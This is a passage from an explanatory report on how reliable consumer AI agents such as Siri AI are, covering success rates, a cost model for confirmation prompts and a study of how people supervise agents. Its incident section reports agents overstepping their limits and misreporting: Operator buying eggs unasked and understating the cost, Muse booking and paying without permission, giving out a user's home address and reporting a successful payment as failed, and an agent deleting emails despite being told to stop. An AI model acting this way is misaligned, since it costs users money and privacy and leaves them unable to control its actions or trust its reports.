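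Two of the experiments are consistent with this concern. At the imaginary store, tasks that required more changes to the database were harder for the agent. On the simulated iPhone, the success rate fell from 82% on single-app tasks to 37% on multi-app tasks, which is about the rate expected from five independent steps that each succeed 82% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the multi-app tasks differed in other ways and agents often ran out of steps.

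Checking each step and retrying failures can make a skill much more reliable. If each step succeeds on the first attempt 95% of the time, and Siri AI detects every failure and retries once with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and a four-step skill works 99% of the time. Silent failures don't trigger a retry, so if Siri AI detects only half of the failures, the skill works about 90% of the time. Retrying doesn't help with a request that fails every time, and it can duplicate an order that already went through.

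Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the effect of retrying on desktop tasks. Without retries, GPT-5 succeeded three times in a row on 45% of the tasks. This rose to 56% when the agent was notified of failures and could retry up to five times, and to 63% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. However, the notifications came from the program that scored the tasks. An assistant on a real phone has no such program and must detect errors itself or rely on the user to report them.

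Clearer instructions alone raised GPT-5's rate to 58%, slightly more than retrying without an explanation did. The researchers wrote these instructions using the scoring rules, so ordinary users would probably gain less. Still, the result suggests that a clarifying question before the first attempt can help as much as several more attempts.

### What carries over to Siri AI

None of the results described here come from Apple's models, so the success rates are not estimates for Siri AI. Many of the tasks were also harder than ordinary requests. An agent that fails half of its customer-service calls might still set a timer correctly almost every time.

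In other respects, the tests were easier than real use. The imitation apps didn't update, the agents never had to work out whether the phone or the Watch should answer, and they never had to act while the phone was locked. The voice tests were closer to how people use Siri AI, but they involved long calls over a simulated telephone line rather than short commands to a nearby device.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is more likely to carry over to Siri AI. It appeared in typed and spoken tests, and in models from several companies. Rabanser and colleagues still found variation after setting the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could. Siri AI also relies on large language models, so it probably has the same problem, and podfeet's intermittent trouble with Telegram is consistent with that.

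Siri AI is also likely to get details wrong in otherwise correct actions, because it relies on a language model to fill them in, as the tested assistants do.

Developers in the preview can run repeated tests on their own apps instead of relying on these comparisons. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the tests begin, trying equivalent versions of each request, and reporting both the number and severity of errors. It also advises against combining the results into a single score, and suggests more runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious. Even 30 successes in a row for one request would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

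## When a wrong action costs more than the time saved

Most people will put up with Siri AI getting one timer in 100 wrong, because they only lose a few seconds or overcook some pasta, but few will let it make payments if it sends one in 100 to the wrong person. A developer therefore can't tell from the failure rate alone whether an app action is reliable enough to offer.

*Siri's Growing Pains* (Seitz, 2025) similarly argues that AI with 90% accuracy works well in writing or advertising, but that even 99% is too low for medical diagnosis or flying a plane. Dinner orders and hotel bookings fall somewhere in between.

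### What makes a mistake expensive

A mistake usually costs more if the user can't undo it, if it affects someone else, or if it involves money.

Some actions are only partly reversible. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a study that classifies the effects of actions in phone apps, separates actions a user can reverse instantly from actions that take several steps to reverse. It also covers anything that remains after a reversal, such as a notification or a confirmation email. For example, if Siri AI invites the wrong colleague to a meeting, the user can delete the event within seconds, but the colleague may already have read the invitation.

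| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who else does it affect? | What can it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a timer | Yes, at once | Usually nobody | A spoiled meal |
| Adding food to a basket | Yes, until checkout | Nobody | Nothing until the user pays |
| Sending a message | Not once someone has read it | The recipient and anyone the message mentions | Embarrassment or lost privacy |
| Booking a table | Usually, by canceling | The restaurant | Sometimes a fee |
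| Ordering dinner | Only for a few minutes | The restaurant and the driver | The price of the meal |
| Booking a non-refundable room | No | The host | The full price |

The same action can also belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. Sending a "running late" message to the wrong friend does little harm, but sending them medical results may do a great deal.

### A model of costs and benefits

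The average gain from asking an assistant to do something, measured in seconds, is

*pB* − *dR* − *sH* − *V*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *d* the chance of a visible failure and *s* the chance of a silent one. *B* is the time the user saves when the request works, *R* the time needed to repair a visible failure, *H* the harm of a silent failure converted into time, and *V* the time spent confirming the action. The formula is a simple expected-utility model, which weighs each outcome by its probability. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) credits the researcher Horvitz with the best-known models of this kind for single decisions by software.

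The next table uses invented figures, in which Siri AI succeeds 95% of the time, fails visibly 4% of the time and fails silently 1% of the time, and a visible failure takes 30 seconds to repair. A correct reminder saves 20 seconds, and a wrong one wastes 600 seconds (ten minutes). A correct order saves 120 seconds, and a wrong one wastes 14,400 seconds (four hours). The four hours might be one hour spent complaining to the company and three spent earning the money for the bill.

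| Request | *pB* | *dR* | *sH* | *V* | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, no confirmation | 19 | 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 12 seconds |
| Order, no confirmation | 114 | 1.2 | 144 | 0 | −31 seconds |
| Order, 5-second confirmation | 114 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 5 | 93 seconds |
| Reminder, 5-second confirmation | 19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 12 seconds |

Without a confirmation, the order loses time on average. It saves six times as much time as the reminder when it works, but a silent failure wastes 24 times as much. The confirmation in the table turns nine in ten silent failures into visible ones, which makes the order worthwhile. It makes almost no difference to the reminder, because it takes 5 seconds and prevents only about 5 seconds of lost time.

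A confirmation is generally worth its time if *V* is less than *s* × *c* × (*H* − *R*), where *c* is the share of silent failures that it catches. For the order, a 5-second confirmation would need to catch only 4% of silent failures to make up for the time it takes. It would need to catch about a quarter of them for the order as a whole to save any time.

The kind of failure can matter more than how often an assistant fails. According to a Bloomberg report that Seitz quotes, the head of Siri said in March 2025 that the features Apple had postponed worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. If an assistant worked 80% of the time but always failed visibly, then with the same invented figures it would save an average of 90 seconds per order without confirmation, while the assistant that succeeds 95% of the time would lose 31 seconds. For orders, Apple and developers may therefore gain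 more by making errors visible than by raising the success rate.

Users would find it hard to learn this from experience. If 1% of orders failed silently, someone who orders dinner once a week would have a silent failure about once every two years. Until then, Siri AI would seem to save them two minutes a week.

The model uses an average, so it treats one ruinous mistake as equal to many small ones, although most people would rather lose $10 a hundred times than $1,000 at once when the rent is due. *H* leaves out harm to other people unless the user chooses to count it. The failure rates also exclude the risk that someone deliberately manipulates the assistant.

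### Whether people read confirmations

The gain of 93 seconds depends on users catching nine wrong orders in ten. They may catch fewer, because people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. People also tend to accept what automated systems propose without checking it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary people supervise an everyday assistant. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, which included email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them.

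One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40%).

| Unrequested action | Share who approved it when asked about every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
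| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Approval doesn't prove that someone failed to read the prompt, because a call to the airport sounds helpful and many participants may have wanted it. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The participants also knew that no real money was at stake, so they may have been less careful than with their own credit cards.

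However, these errors were easier to spot than many that Siri AI could make, because each prompt described an action that the participant had not asked for. An error is harder to spot when the user did ask for the action and only one detail is wrong, such as last year's address in a prompt for a dinner order.

Participants in this group spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, and refused about 6% of the actions that the tasks required. If users caught 60% of wrong orders, refused 6% of correct ones and took 8 seconds to decide, the invented order would save about 38 seconds instead of 93. That is still much better than losing 31, so a confirmation can help even if people often approve actions they shouldn't.

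Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions itself and left ten for the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that they were asked about.

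The third group's result is less certain, because its members saw only the actions that their own rules had left open, and Yan added people to this group after the first random assignment. Even so, fatigue from too many prompts can't easily explain why the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share. People who had just written rules may have felt protected by them and relaxed. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so users' confidence in a confirmation system is a poor measure of how well it protects them.

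The experiment took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people would respond to months of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence from longer use. It reviewed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents that handle files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. A few reports involved both problems.

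These reports can't show how often a prompt prevented harm, because people don't file incident reports about mistakes they catch in time. People who run agents on their files also see far more prompts than people who order dinner by voice. But the 31 unclear prompts support the earlier point that a confirmation for an order should name the meal, the price and the address.

### Purchases, bookings and messages that went wrong

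None of the autumn's accounts of Siri AI describes a wrong purchase or booking. Other consumer assistants made several in 2025 and 2026.

In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The column, which the NZ Herald republished, describes how Operator bought a dozen without asking. The eggs cost $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31, but Operator reported it as $19.68. The columnist had already learned of the purchase from a credit card alert.

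OpenAI told the columnist that Operator should have requested confirmation before buying anything, and that the company was examining why it sometimes didn't. A confirmation step offers little protection if the same model that makes the mistakes also triggers it.

A safety researcher had a similar problem with an open-source agent she had told to "confirm before acting". According to Yan, it began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction, like a rule written in a skill, did not guarantee that the agent would ask first.

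Leaving the final purchase to a person doesn't always prevent a mistake. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports that the investor Matt Smith's agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in an online cart, although eggs weren't on the shopping list he had given it. Smith checked out the cart himself and received the 72 eggs in November 2026.

Many of the other cases involve Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports that Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Waldvogel (2026) quotes the same investigation, in which an employee says Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Citing Ars Technica, hrbrmstr (2026), in *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About*,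 adds that Muse enrolled another employee in dog insurance for $888 a month. The employee had been paying $200 and could not get a refund. Meta called the examples that Reuters raised "isolated incidents".

Muse also made a mistake that affected someone other than its user. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., and at 9:27 Muse told him "Yep I'm here!" on Robb's behalf. Nobody came down, and the buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

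David Singleton, who works on Muse, responded that Meta had consistently found in similar reports that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission. Robb says Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes trouble with a hotel booking. The details here are less certain because they come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary published without human review. According to the summary, Muse reported a successful payment as failed. It had also booked the same stay twice, and the hotel's staff canceled one booking to save the reporter another $408 plus taxes.

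Like the complaints about Siri AI, these cases don't show how often mistakes happen, and people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November. Muse and Operator can also browse the web, which gives them more ways to make an expensive mistake than Siri AI has. But Siri AI could still make a mistaken purchase, such as 72 eggs, through a grocery app that offers a "place order" action.

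### Who pays for a mistake

The harm of a wrong order depends partly on whether the customer can get a refund. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". According to Paul, Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's largest banks are warning customers to be careful with AI purchases.

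The Conversation's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) discusses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the information each party to a purchase received. In a dispute, this record can show what the agent did, but it doesn't settle who should pay for something the user never approved.

A clear refund policy could be almost as valuable as a confirmation. If a delivery company refunded every wrong order, and sorting out the mistake took the customer one hour instead of four, the hypothetical order would save about 77 seconds overall without a confirmation. Refunds also don't depend on a tired customer reading a prompt, but they don't help when a private message goes to the wrong person.

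### The case against asking too often

People also make mistakes when they tap through apps, such as leaving an old address in place, picking the wrong date or pressing "buy" twice. The model so far leaves out these mistakes, which biases the comparison against Siri AI.

If people placing orders by hand got one in 200 wrong without noticing, and each mistake wasted the same four hours, their mistakes would add an average of 72 seconds per order. Even without a confirmation, Siri AI would then be about 41 seconds faster on average than ordering by hand, instead of 31 seconds slower. The two would break even if people got about one order in 460 wrong.

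This is the best argument for letting Siri AI act without a prompt, but nobody has measured the two error rates on the same orders. Customers who order by hand can also catch mistakes, because they see the basket, the address and the total before paying. Siri AI saves time partly by skipping those screens.

Confirmations can also use up the time an assistant saves. Based on the figures from Yan's experiment, one prompt would cut the time saved on the reminder from 12 seconds to about 4, and a second would result in a net loss of time. A prompt is more of a burden when the user is driving, cooking or walking with the phone in a pocket, because those are the times when it is most convenient to speak and least convenient to look at a screen.

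Zhou and colleagues looked for a compromise between checking every step and checking only at the end. In preliminary interviews with eight people, seven disliked waiting until the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". They then built a model that places checks where they should save the most time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with them.

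Their model depends on the user being able to find an error, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. That works for a travel plan or a spreadsheet, but not for a payment, which needs a check beforehand even if the check saves little time on average.

Designers can limit confirmation prompts to actions that are hard to reverse. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent whose developers label each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, which is labeled always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a second AI model decides whether to ask. A dinner order under this system might need only one prompt, at payment, though the second model could misjudge a button that places an order.

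*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle level for actions of moderate risk, in which the agent announces what it is doing and gives the user a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. This suits a message to a friend, because the user doesn't have to do anything if the message is right. But it protects only users who notice the announcement, and someone who has just put the phone away probably won't.

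The guide also suggests that an agent could learn to stop asking about actions that a user always approves. That seems safe for web searches, the guide's example, but it would be a mistake for purchases, because a user who approves every request may have stopped reading the requests.
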